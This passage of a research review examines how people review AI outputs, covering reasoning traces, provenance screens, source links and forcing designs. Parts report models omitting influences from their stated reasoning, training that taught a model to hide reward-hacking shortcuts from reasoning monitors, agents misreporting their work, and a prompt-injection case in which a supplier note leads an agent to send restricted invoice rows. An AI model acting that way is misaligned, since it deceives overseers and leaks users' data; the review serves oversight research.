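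In the easiest version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. However, a person doesn't need to find the mistake if software can already mark where the answer goes wrong. Even the ordinary drawn route was unusually helpful, because every wrong suggestion had a visible fault.

People also checked more when they had more to gain. In another experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues paid a bonus for each correct maze, and people overrelied on the AI less when the bonus was 50 cents than when it was one cent.

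The same reasoning gives a simple condition for a clerk, who only has to send a bad draft back and doesn't need to find the right answer. Let $B$ be what the clerk gains by catching an error, $k$ the effort of one check, and $p$ the prevalence of errors. If a check always reveals an error, checking is worthwhile when

$$pB > k.$$

In the mazes, $p$ was 20%, so catching an error had to be worth more than five checks. If ten of the insurer's 1,000 drafts are wrong, $p$ is 1%, and catching an error has to be worth more than 100 checks. $B$ is the clerk's own gain from catching an error, which may be far smaller than the harm the error would do to the customer. A clerk whose manager counts only drafts processed per hour gains almost nothing by catching one.

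An organisation can encourage checking by lowering $k$ or by raising $B$, for instance by rewarding people who catch seeded errors. Forced provenance review does neither on its own. It stops the clerk from approving a draft with no effort, and once the clerk has the schedule open, reading it properly takes only a little more work. But the clerk can still do only the minimum needed to enable the approve button.

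### Explanations that a person can verify

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that, in general, an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. For example, if an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm, a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia stating this verifies the answer. But highlighting the enthusiastic opening of a film review does not verify that the review is positive, because the critic may later call the film terrible.

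To support this, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five results where it did, a person and an AI together did better than either alone. Of the 24 where it did not, 21 showed no such gain. The other three did, but people performed just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence. Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and the results they sorted were already known. The maze experiments are better evidence because the researchers changed the explanation and measured the effect.

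By the same argument, some explanations help with only part of a decision. A drawn route that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is reachable. If the route crosses a wall, the suggested exit might still be right, because another route could lead to it. Fok and Weld also imagine a maze with three reachable exits, where the task is to find the nearest one. They predict that drawing the route to one exit wouldn't help much, because the person would need to compare all three.

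Many of the clerk's decisions resemble that last maze. The clerk can verify the lapse date from a quotation of the policy schedule. But whatever the AI quotes, the clerk still has to search the file to check that nothing else in it changes the decision, such as a letter reinstating the policy. And some questions, such as whether a customer took "reasonable care" of the pipes, may have no answer that an explanation can prove.

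### Reading a language model's working

Language models now write the kind of argument that Bansal and colleagues had to prepare by hand, and people can read pages of a model's working before accepting its answer. Two experiments from 2026 had very different results, probably mainly because people could check the steps in only one of them.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, recruited 50 people from university classes to look for errors in solutions by OpenAI's GPT-5. The problems involved arithmetic, logic or facts from a supplied text. The researchers planted one error in some of the solutions and presented the solutions in six formats. When the model had simply been told to think step by step, participants located the planted error 95.5% of the time and wrongly reported an error in 7.7% of the sound solutions. When the model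 had first written a plan and then followed it, they located the planted error 57.1% of the time and wrongly reported an error in 19.2% of the sound solutions.

Yet slightly more participants chose the planned format as their favourite (26%) than chose plain steps (22%). An organisation that asked its staff which review screen they liked best could easily pick the worse one.

These percentages come from small samples. The false-alarm rates are consistent with two mistakes in 26 solutions and five in 26, a difference that could be chance. The difference in locating errors, about 21 out of 22 versus 12 out of 21, is less likely to be chance. The test was also much easier than reviewing a queue, because solutions averaged about four steps, the software asked about errors every time, and participants could redo the sums themselves.

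Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, deliberately took away the ability to check. They gave high school graduates problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges, which are too hard for most people with that education. Each participant saw eight answers from the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups, which differed in what the software showed with the answer:

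| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers refused | Right answers refused | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.8% | 39.6% | 0.2 |
| Full reasoning trace | 46.0% | 25.0% | 0.6 |
| Summary of the trace | 49.0% | 34.0% | 0.4 |
| Argument for the answer | 42.0% | 26.0% | 0.4 |
| Arguments for and against | 53.1% | 32.3% | 0.5 |

Every group was poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, as shown by the $d'$ values in the last column, which are calculated from the other two columns. Guessing gives a $d'$ of 0, and the pharmacists who checked tablets without AI reached about 2.5.

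In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw a reasoning trace accepted more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, but rejected almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. These figures don't quite support the paper's conclusion that traces persuade people to accept answers whether they are right or wrong. Rejecting fewer right answers has some value to an organisation, but forced provenance review is meant to catch the wrong ones.

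The group that saw arguments for and against the answer caught the largest share of errors, about seven percentage points more than the group that saw nothing. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the 95% confidence interval for that difference is wide, from roughly 7 points worse to 21 points better. The result is promising enough to test on a larger scale, and it fits the gains that some trials of structured reflection found.

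Traces affected people's confidence more than their accuracy. When participants said that a trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time but judged it correctly only 55.8% of the time. Kim and colleagues (2025), whose earlier experiment Palod and colleagues summarise, likewise found that explanations from language models made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers.

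People who miss an error also have no reason to become more cautious. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested readers on chains of reasoning with planted flaws. Those who noticed a flaw trusted the model much less, but those who missed it trusted the model nearly as much as people who had read sound reasoning. Readers found missing steps the hardest flaws to detect. A reader can catch a wrong sum by redoing it, but has to know what should have been there to notice a missing step.

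### What does a reviewer attest to by approving the reasoning?

Suppose the clerk ticks a box that reads "I have reviewed the AI's reasoning and approve it." The clerk is vouching for the facts and the argument, but a customer or a court may think the clerk is also confirming that the reasons shown were the real reasons for the AI's decision. The clerk can't tell from the screen whether they were.

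Fok and Weld argue that the real reasons matter little for a single decision. People often reach a conclusion quickly and work out a justification afterwards. A doctor who recognises shingles at a glance may then list the signs for a colleague. The colleague can use the list to check the diagnosis, even though the doctor didn't use it to recognise the disease.

The AI's real reasons matter more across many decisions than in a single one. Suppose the insurer's AI is quicker to deny claims from one part of town and finds a debatable exclusion to cite each time. Every rationale might be defensible when the clerk reads it, and every attestation honest. The insurer would discover the pattern only by comparing decisions across neighbourhoods, and it might think the signed approvals made that comparison unnecessary.

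There is good evidence that a model's stated reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers added a hint about the answer to a question. In cases where the model used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1, the model that Palod and colleagues used, 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

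Training can make the problem worse. Developers train models by rewarding good results, and models sometimes find shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work otherwise. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a more recent case, a training run at Google in which developers accidentally applied a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

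Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that penalised what the model wrote in its reasoning and did not contribute to any released model. During training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. If the 26% reflects the number of shortcuts taken, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading process, mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. Google gives the result as an example of why it avoids such penalties.

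An organisation could repeat this mistake through its own approval process. If reviewers send back drafts with suspicious reasoning, and the developer trains the next version of the AI on their decisions, the AI may learn to write less suspicious reasoning without making better decisions. This pressure grows as reviewers read the reasoning more closely. An insurer that wants the reasoning to stay informative should be careful about training on those refusals.

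A model can also misreport its work without showing any plan to do so. According to the Alignment Forum post *why do models task game*, models that misrepresent what they have done often write nothing more revealing beforehand than "Let me summarize what I've done." The post leaves open whether this is deception or a habit that happens to produce false reports. A reviewer would find nothing to object to in that line.

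Most reviewers won't see the full trace. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary of the model's reasoning. People are also poor judges of whether an explanation reflects how an AI reached its answer. In the exam experiment, a different model wrote the argument for the answer after the answer was complete. People rated that argument as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached the answer 83.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the actual trace.

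### What incomplete reasoning can still reveal

Stated reasoning can still help a reviewer. At the end of Google's training run, 63.6% of the model's shortcuts still appeared in its stated reasoning (down from 88.8% at the start), and a reader who knew what to look for could have caught many of them. Incomplete reasoning can also contain a visible mistake, and participants in the experiment by Lim and colleagues found most of the mistakes when the steps were clear enough to check.

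The exam experiment also offers some support for this. When participants said a trace had not helped them, they accepted the answer only 35.6% of the time. In those cases 66.7% of their judgements were right, compared with 55.8% when they had found the trace helpful. Some wrong answers evidently came with traces that looked wrong even to people who couldn't solve the problem. But participants weren't randomly assigned to find a trace helpful or unhelpful, so the difference may partly reflect which problems they were looking at.

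A flaw in the reasoning is therefore a good reason to look more closely, though it doesn't prove the decision is wrong. The AI might give the wrong lapse date for a policy that never covered burst pipes. Fok and Weld warn that people may reject a correct answer because of a bad explanation, which would add to the false-refusal rate. Reasoning without a visible flaw is much weaker evidence that the decision is right, because the model may have left something out or, as in the burst pipe claim, started from a false premise.

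An attestation could read "I found no error in the stated reasoning," which a clerk can honestly sign, rather than "the reasoning is sound," which the clerk can't know. A more useful attestation would name a fact and the document that confirms it.

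## Does showing where an output came from help people refuse bad ones?

A clerk can't name the document that confirms a fact unless the software shows where the fact came from. For a drafted claim decision, the sources are the policy schedule and the rest of the claim file. An AI agent's proposed action has a longer history, because the agent may have read, copied and changed several files before it asks for approval. People are much more likely to see this history if the software shows it on the approval screen than if it's behind a link.

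### An invoice file with a history

Each of the 80 volunteers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues used one of four screens to approve or deny an agent's actions. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to reconcile some supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". A note from one supplier contains planted instructions, which lead the agent to copy individual invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor.

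Nothing in that request looks wrong, because the agent is allowed to send files, the user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name is ordinary. A reviewer has to connect the file with the rows that went into it, and those rows with the user's restriction, to see the problem.

The simplest screen gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient, all of which were correct in this case. The third also included the user's restriction and a log of every earlier step, including the one where the agent selected the invoice rows. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but connected them in a statement just above the buttons that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The statement did not include the fact that this broke the user's restriction, so reviewers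 still had to compare the two.

Each screen had 20 volunteers, and together they made 960 decisions.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 1.3 |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 1.4 |
| Restriction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 1.6 |
| Same facts, joined up | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 1.8 |

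Most of the improvement came from giving people facts they didn't have before. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the first screen and the third. A rough 95% confidence interval is 10 to 35 points, but the true uncertainty is somewhat greater because decisions by the same person are correlated.

The gain from joining the facts up is less certain. After adjustment for the type and length of task, the approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the fourth screen than with the third, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Volunteers decided about five seconds faster with the fourth screen. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, they approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen, so a single sentence may be too short to explain a long chain.

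The study has other limits. Half the requests were unsafe, a far larger share than in the insurer's queue. Hossain and colleagues call their analysis exploratory and did not register it in advance. The sessions lasted only about 20 minutes.

The study also showed volunteers the provenance log without requiring them to attest to anything. They could have ignored it, though the longer decision times suggest that many read at least some of it. The results therefore support displaying the evidence to reviewers, but they don't show whether making reviewers confirm that they have read it would catch more errors.

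### Faster checking and false confidence

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also tried to improve a display that already contained the evidence. They asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to judge answers that an agent had found by browsing the web. Half of the answers were wrong. For some tasks, participants saw the agent's ordinary trace, a long list of steps with screenshots. For others, the screen also listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made, with links to the relevant steps. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross.

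Participants who spotted a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new display, down from 271 with the ordinary trace. Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, which is only two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The two extra correct judgements were on good answers, since participants refused two of these with the ordinary trace and none with the new display.

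The new display did raise participants' confidence in the judgements where they missed an error, from an average of 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. Each average covers only 11 judgements, and the confidence interval barely excludes no effect, but the direction is worrying because a reviewer who feels sure has less reason to ask a colleague.

The ticks may partly explain this. They were based on the agent's own account, so the display showed a green tick even when the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met.

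Participants in an earlier round of the research often accepted wrong answers because the agent's process seemed sensible. One wrote, "The steps it followed from the plan seem logical." Participants caught 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, the worst result, and 65% when shown a list of requirements and assumptions. The two designs were tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. But a list of steps could easily reassure the insurance clerk in the same way. "Opened the claim file, read the policy schedule, compared the dates" describes a sound procedure, but the agent could have followed it and still misread the month.

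The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Both of Grunde-McLaughlin's displays contained the full trace, so comparing them is like comparing Hossain's third and fourth screens, where the benefit was also uncertain. Reviewers clearly caught more errors when they were given new facts, but neither study shows that they catch more when software rearranges facts they already have. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin's experiment could also use a browser, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays.

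People may not do this much checking in their ordinary work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 software developers who said they oversaw agents with spot checks and rules of thumb, without reviewing everything.

Showing provenance can also make people more suspicious without changing what they do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that breaks an AI's answer into separate claims and matches each one to evidence in the source papers. It marks claims that have no support and lists claims in the papers that the answer left out. Twenty-six NASA researchers edited AI-written text with this tool and with an ordinary interface that cited sources. They trusted the AI less when using the tool (3.68 out of 7, compared with 4.22), but they kept about as much of its text. The average similarity between the draft and the final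 version was 0.75 with the tool and 0.73 without it.

That measure counts changed words, so it would miss a researcher who fixed a serious error by changing one number. But the researchers' comments suggest that many did little checking. Over half mentioned the time limit of about 20 minutes per task, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". A clerk with a long queue faces similar time pressure.

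### Do people open source links?

Many AI systems put their evidence behind a link, and people rarely click it. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages That Produce an AI Overview*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed a month of web browsing by 900 American adults who agreed to share it with the Pew Research Center. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI-written summary with links to its sources. People clicked one of those links in about 1% of visits to such pages. When Pew's findings came out in 2025, Google criticised the methodology and called the searches unrepresentative, according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*.

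Even if the 1% is accurate, it comes from people with no duty to check anything. Someone who wants to know how long to boil an egg has little reason to open a source. People in experiments check more often, though still not usually:

- Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let people ask a chatbot any ten questions and rate how far they trusted the answers. Participants checked the citations for 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and 42% of participants did so at least once. A check could mean only moving the mouse over a citation to see its web address.
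- Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with an AI's answers. Participants opened at least one source for about 26% of the answers that had them, but 189 of the 308 never opened any.

Kim's team had earlier watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT, and the participants opened sources 63.8% of the time. The tasks differed, and some participants had asked for sources themselves, but being watched probably also made them more careful.

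Chatbots often appeal to a source without linking to it. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 489,283 exchanges between people and chatbots. Among answers that users could have checked, 31.9% appealed to research, reports, experts or some other authority, while only 1.33% contained a written web address. Some links may have been lost when people saved or shared their chats, so the real gap may be smaller. At the insurer, the same problem would arise if a draft began "According to the policy schedule" but gave the clerk no way to open the schedule.

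### Links that reassure people who don't open them

A link can affect readers' judgement even if they don't open it. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults AI-written answers on subjects such as gun control and vaccination. Adding reference links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, by about the same amount whether the links were valid or led to broken or invented sources.

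Participants in a study by Ding and colleagues were slightly more discerning, trusting answers with relevant citations more than answers with citations the software had picked at random from other people's questions. But they still trusted answers with random citations more than answers with none, and they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

Both experiments measured trust, and neither asked people to refuse bad answers, so they can't show how many more errors a reviewer would approve because of a link. But they suggest that a "sources" button may reassure a reviewer who never presses it.

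The extra trust seems unwarranted, since there is little sign that answers with more citations are right more often. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers about the news and was right 85.0% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources in only 84.7% of its answers but was right 93.7% of the time. Across six chatbots, the correlation between citation rate and accuracy was weak and not statistically significant, though six is too few to rule out a real relationship.

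Developers may add links anyway, because users like them. *Search Arena* (2025) found that people comparing two AI answers tended to prefer the one with more citations.

### What people gain by opening the source

The experiment by Kim and colleagues gives the best evidence on whether source links improve decisions. Each participant answered eight factual questions after seeing answers from an AI, which was wrong on four. The researchers showed the AI's answers with an explanation, three source links, both or neither. They checked that the sources were real and relevant.

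Links to sources helped even though most people ignored them. When the AI gave no explanation, participants accepted 68.2% of its wrong answers with links and 78.2% without. They also accepted more of its right answers with links (73.4%, compared with 67.2% without), so the links did not simply make them more likely to refuse.

Participants who opened a source did much better than those who didn't:

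| | Wrong answers refused | Right answers refused | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No links | 19.5% | 27.3% | −0.3 |
| Links, none opened | 24.2% | 25.2% | 0.0 |
| Links, at least one opened | 37.0% | 18.3% | 0.6 |

The negative $d'$ means that participants without links did worse than chance. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the AI's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones. Participants who had links but did not open them did about as well as chance, and only those who opened a source could tell right answers from wrong ones.

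Like the medical students with their drug reference, people chose what to open, so some of this difference may reflect who they were. If a rule had made everyone open a source, and everyone had then done as well as those who chose to, participants with links would have refused 37% of wrong answers, up from about 27%. They would still have accepted the other 63% with a real and relevant source open. Opening sources was also associated with spending about twice as long on a question (2.11 minutes compared with 1.08).

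The figure may be low partly because a link leads to a whole document, and the reader has to find the right sentence in it. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) makes this point about medical answers and proposes testing whether each claim comes with an exact quotation that supports it. Software can confirm that a quotation appears in the source, but deciding whether it supports the claim takes judgement.

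*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared giving people a whole document with giving them selected passages. In the study, 162 people checked facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about wildlife research, such as the location of a study. About 30% of the answers were wrong; one, for example, gave Alberta, Canada, for a study in Scotland. One group could open the full article, another could open the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer, and a third could open a second AI's explanation of whether the answer was right.

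As with forced review, this experiment's results come from people who looked at the evidence, because the researchers discarded results from articles where a participant had opened little or none of it.

The paper reports how often people were right overall, $a$, and how often they accepted the AI's answer, $g$. Because 30% of the answers were wrong, these are enough to estimate the error-catch rate $E$ and the false-refusal rate $F$:

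$$a = 0.7(1-F) + 0.3E, \qquad g = 0.7(1-F) + 0.3(1-E).$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $a - g = 0.6E - 0.3$, which can be solved for $E$ and then $F$.

| Evidence opened | Wrong answers caught | Right answers refused | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 74% | 9% | 45.8 s |
| Three passages | 81% | 16% | 33.0 s |
| AI's explanation | 41% | 2% | 25.4 s |

The times cover only correct judgements. People with the full article still missed about a quarter of the errors, although the article contained every answer. People with the passages took less time and caught a few more errors, but they also refused more right answers. All three groups were about equally able to tell right answers from wrong ones, with a $d'$ of roughly 1.8 to 2.0, and differed mainly in how readily they refused. The explanation made people accept more answers, both right and wrong,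 as explanations did in many of the earlier experiments on AI reasoning.

Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have refused an answer when the passages didn't contain enough to settle it. This would be sensible, but it would also lead people to reject good answers. When an answer drew on several parts of an article, such as a list of threats to a species, people were less accurate with passages than with the full article, though the difference could be chance.

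### Errors that a source can't reveal

Even a careful check of every source can miss errors, because an AI can quote a source correctly and draw the wrong conclusion from it. One of the wrong answers used by Kim and colleagues was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The AI's explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which puts Brazil's share at roughly half. A reviewer who checked both figures against a reference work would find them correct.

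Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction of this kind. Participants accepted those answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. Contradictions therefore made participants warier, but participants still usually accepted answers that the accompanying explanations disproved.

A list of sources also can't show what the AI failed to find. In an early study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 people used an agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. For six of them, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three of the six noticed. One participant in the later experiment, who had no way to check whether the agent's search was complete, said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

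Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested a tool that addresses part of this problem by listing what an answer omitted, which it can do because it works from a fixed set of papers. An insurer's software could similarly list every document in a claim file that the draft doesn't mention, which might lead the clerk to a letter reinstating the policy. It couldn't list a letter misfiled under another customer's name.

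A source may also be poor, and showing it helps only if the reviewer acts on that information. Another participant in the aquarium task noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website, but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

The record of an agent's work may also be wrong. One person asked the same agent to order a pizza with two extras. The agent logged that it had added three items to the basket, and the person believed it, but the basket held only two. The design by Hossain and colleagues guards against this by having separate software record what the agent does instead of relying on the agent's description. Reviewers must then trust that software and the sentence it writes above the buttons. The volunteers saw only correct sentences, and Hossain and colleagues recommend testing whether people would notice a wrong one.

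## Does forcing people to engage with an AI's answer reduce overreliance?

People can accept a wrong answer without thinking even when the evidence is on the screen. Designers of AI tools have therefore borrowed cognitive forcing functions from medicine, where they have had modest and uneven effects on diagnosis. An AI tool has one advantage over a doctor's checklist because it can control when the person sees the AI's answer and how much of it.

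### Five designs

One design makes people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. The insurance clerk would read the claim file, record "pay" or "deny", and only then see the AI's draft. This makes the check close to independent, because the clerk can't anchor on the draft in that first decision. But the clerk also has to do the whole job, so the AI saves much less time.

A milder version delays the draft by, say, 30 seconds in the hope that the clerk will start on the file while waiting, though the clerk could also spend the time on something else. Or the software can show the draft only when the clerk clicks a button, so that a clerk who already feels sure never has to look at it.

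Two other designs change the explanation. One gives a partial explanation and leaves the reader to complete it. For example, the screen might show the date of the leak and the date the policy lapsed, but leave the clerk to compare them. The other prompts the reader to identify assumptions, which suits an AI that sets out a plan before it starts work. If one step is "compare the date of the loss with the lapse date", the clerk has to say what that step assumes. One assumption is that nobody reinstated the policy after it lapsed, and a clerk who thinks of this may look for a reinstatement letter.

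Unlike forced provenance review, none of these designs makes the clerk open the policy schedule. Experiments on them can still help test another part of the remedy, the idea that compulsory effort improves judgement.

### The meal experiment

In the founding experiment, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021, *To Trust or to Think*) showed 199 American online workers photographs of meals. For each meal, the workers chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten.

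A simulated AI suggested ingredient swaps. In a quarter of the questions, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate (the rice in a curry, say) and suggested removing something else. Anyone who looked carefully at the photograph might have noticed the error.

Three of the screens used forcing. On these screens, people either answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or clicked a button to see it. Two other screens showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. The last screen had no AI. The researchers mainly compared the forcing, explanation and no-AI screens as groups, and found no significant differences among the forcing designs.

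| | No AI | Explanation at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right ingredient removed, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Whole swap right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Whole swap right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing people to engage with its answer more than tripled the share who found the right ingredient and cut the share who followed the AI's bad suggestion from 64% to 48%. Later papers usually cite this result, which is a large effect for a change to the interface.

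But people who had no AI did much better on those questions than people in the forcing groups. Those in the forcing groups who answered before seeing the AI's suggestion should have started out about as accurate as people without AI, so some of them presumably had the right answer and gave it up when they saw that the AI's was different.

Overall accuracy didn't improve either, although Buçinca and colleagues had predicted that it would. People with either kind of AI help did worse than the AI alone, which picked the right ingredient 75% of the time.

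The workers rated the forcing designs as more complex than the plain explanations (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). They also trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use the system often, but those differences could be due to chance. The paper's claim that the most effective designs are the least popular rests mainly on a correlation between disliking or distrusting the system and doing better when the AI was wrong. Someone who already distrusts AI will follow fewer bad suggestions whatever the design, so the correlation doesn't show that a design has to be unpopular to work.

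The researchers also measured need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, and split the workers at the median. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of swaps that were entirely correct from 2% to 11% in the higher group and from 3% to 6% in the lower group, though the second increase could be chance. This pattern is worrying for sign-off because the people most likely to rubber-stamp would benefit least. The pattern is less clear for the simpler choice of which ingredient to remove, where forcing helped both groups by similar amounts (from 8% to 29% in the higher group and from 9% to 26% in the lower group).

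People who enjoy thinking hard trusted the AI less when they were forced to engage with its answers, and they were less willing to use the system. The other participants' ratings hardly changed. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that stricter designs might therefore be acceptable to people who enjoy thinking less, who need them more.

### Doubting the AI or judging it

If forcing helped when the AI was wrong but left overall accuracy where it was, it must have done some harm when the AI was right. The size of that harm follows from the published averages. Let $A$ be the share of all questions that people got right, $W$ the share they got right when the AI was wrong, and $R$ the share they got right when the AI was right, which means accepting its suggestion. The AI was right on 75% of questions, so

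$$A = 0.75R + 0.25W.$$

For the choice of ingredient, this gives an $R$ of about 72% with plain explanations and 67% with forcing. With forcing, people therefore rejected more of the AI's bad suggestions and somewhat more of its good ones.

A forcing design can reduce overreliance by making people doubt the AI in general, so that they refuse more of everything, or by making them better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose the insurance clerk approves 90% of the good drafts and 60% of the bad ones. A warning that the AI makes mistakes might make the clerk more suspicious, lowering those rates to 78% and 40%. In a queue of 1,000 drafts with ten bad ones, the clerk would then stop two more errors but send back about 119 more good drafts. A procedure that cut approvals of bad drafts to 40% and left approvals of good ones at 90% would also stop two more errors, without sending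 back any more good drafts.

The overreliance rate alone can't distinguish these cases, because both clerks accept 40% of the bad drafts. In signal detection terms, only the better procedure raises sensitivity, $d'$.

General doubt can be useful when a large share of the AI's answers are wrong. In the meal experiment, people refused about one extra good suggestion for every extra bad one. If 1% of the suggestions had been wrong instead of 25%, the same changes in behaviour would have meant refusing about 31 extra good suggestions for every extra bad one.

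### Matching faces

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested later or selective advice on a task that border officers and shop assistants do every day. Participants looked at two photographs and decided whether they showed the same person. The advice came from a real face recognition model that was right for 92.5% of the pairs.

In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's verdict automatically for half the pairs and had to press a key to see it for the rest. They pressed the key for 27% of those pairs. Overall accuracy was about the same in both conditions. When the AI was right, the odds of a correct decision were 13% lower with the key than with automatic advice, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. When the AI was wrong, the odds were about 40% higher with the key, but that could be chance because the AI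 was wrong on few pairs.

The key seems to have worked by keeping people from seeing the AI's answer, since those who asked for a verdict were more likely to follow it than those who saw it automatically. People probably asked when they were unsure, and unsure people have trouble spotting bad advice. A clerk who opens the AI's draft only for difficult claims would have the same trouble.

In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict and could ask for its score of how similar the two faces were. They asked for the score on 12% of the right verdicts and 20% of the wrong ones, so they had some sense of when the AI might be mistaken. But when they asked, they were less likely to follow the verdict, whether it was right or wrong, and they made more mistakes than when they didn't ask. A single similarity score gave them nothing to check, so they couldn't use it to tell whether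 their suspicion was justified.

In the third experiment, 86 people judged some pairs without advice and some with the AI's verdict alongside. For the rest, they had to decide first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted them. When the AI wrongly contradicted a correct answer, people kept their answer 84% of the time. But they also rejected 41% of the AI's valid corrections.

The 84% overstates how well this design protects against the AI's mistakes, because it leaves out the pairs on which the person and the AI made the same mistake. These were 26% of the pairs the AI got wrong. The software flagged only disagreements, so these errors went uncorrected. When they are included, people's final answers matched the AI's mistakes more often under this design than when people saw the AI's verdict from the start.

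Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed or selective advice can reduce overreliance, but that people then also reject more good advice. That fits the experiment with the key, but it is hard to accept for the third experiment. There, people saw the AI's verdict after deciding only if they had already disagreed with it, so they were bound to follow it less often than people who saw it for every pair.

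The table shows how often people's final answers agreed with the AI in these two studies. The percentages for right advice in the meal experiment and all the percentages for faces are calculated from the published figures.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredient to remove, explanation at once | 72% | 64% | 0.2 |
| Ingredient to remove, forcing | 67% | 48% | 0.5 |
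| Whole swap, explanation at once | 46% | 30% | 0.4 |
| Whole swap, forcing | 41% | 26% | 0.4 |
| Faces, advice alongside | 94% | 28% | 2.1 |
| Faces, decide first, see AI if it disagrees | 96% | 38% | 2.0 |

Forcing people to engage with the AI's answer made them better at telling good suggestions from bad ones only when they chose which ingredient to remove. For the whole swap, they accepted fewer suggestions of both kinds and were no better at telling them apart. One possible reason is that people can check for an ingredient such as rice by looking at the plate again, but can't judge by eye the flavour calculation that determines the best substitute. Some of the differences in the meal experiment are only a few percentage points, so the pattern is tentative but worth testing.

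In the face task, deciding first brought people's final answers slightly closer to the AI's, which helped in some cases and hurt in others. An insurer that flagged claims only when the clerk and the AI disagreed would get a similar result. If both misread a badly printed date on the policy schedule, the claim goes through, apparently confirmed by both.

### Giving up a right answer

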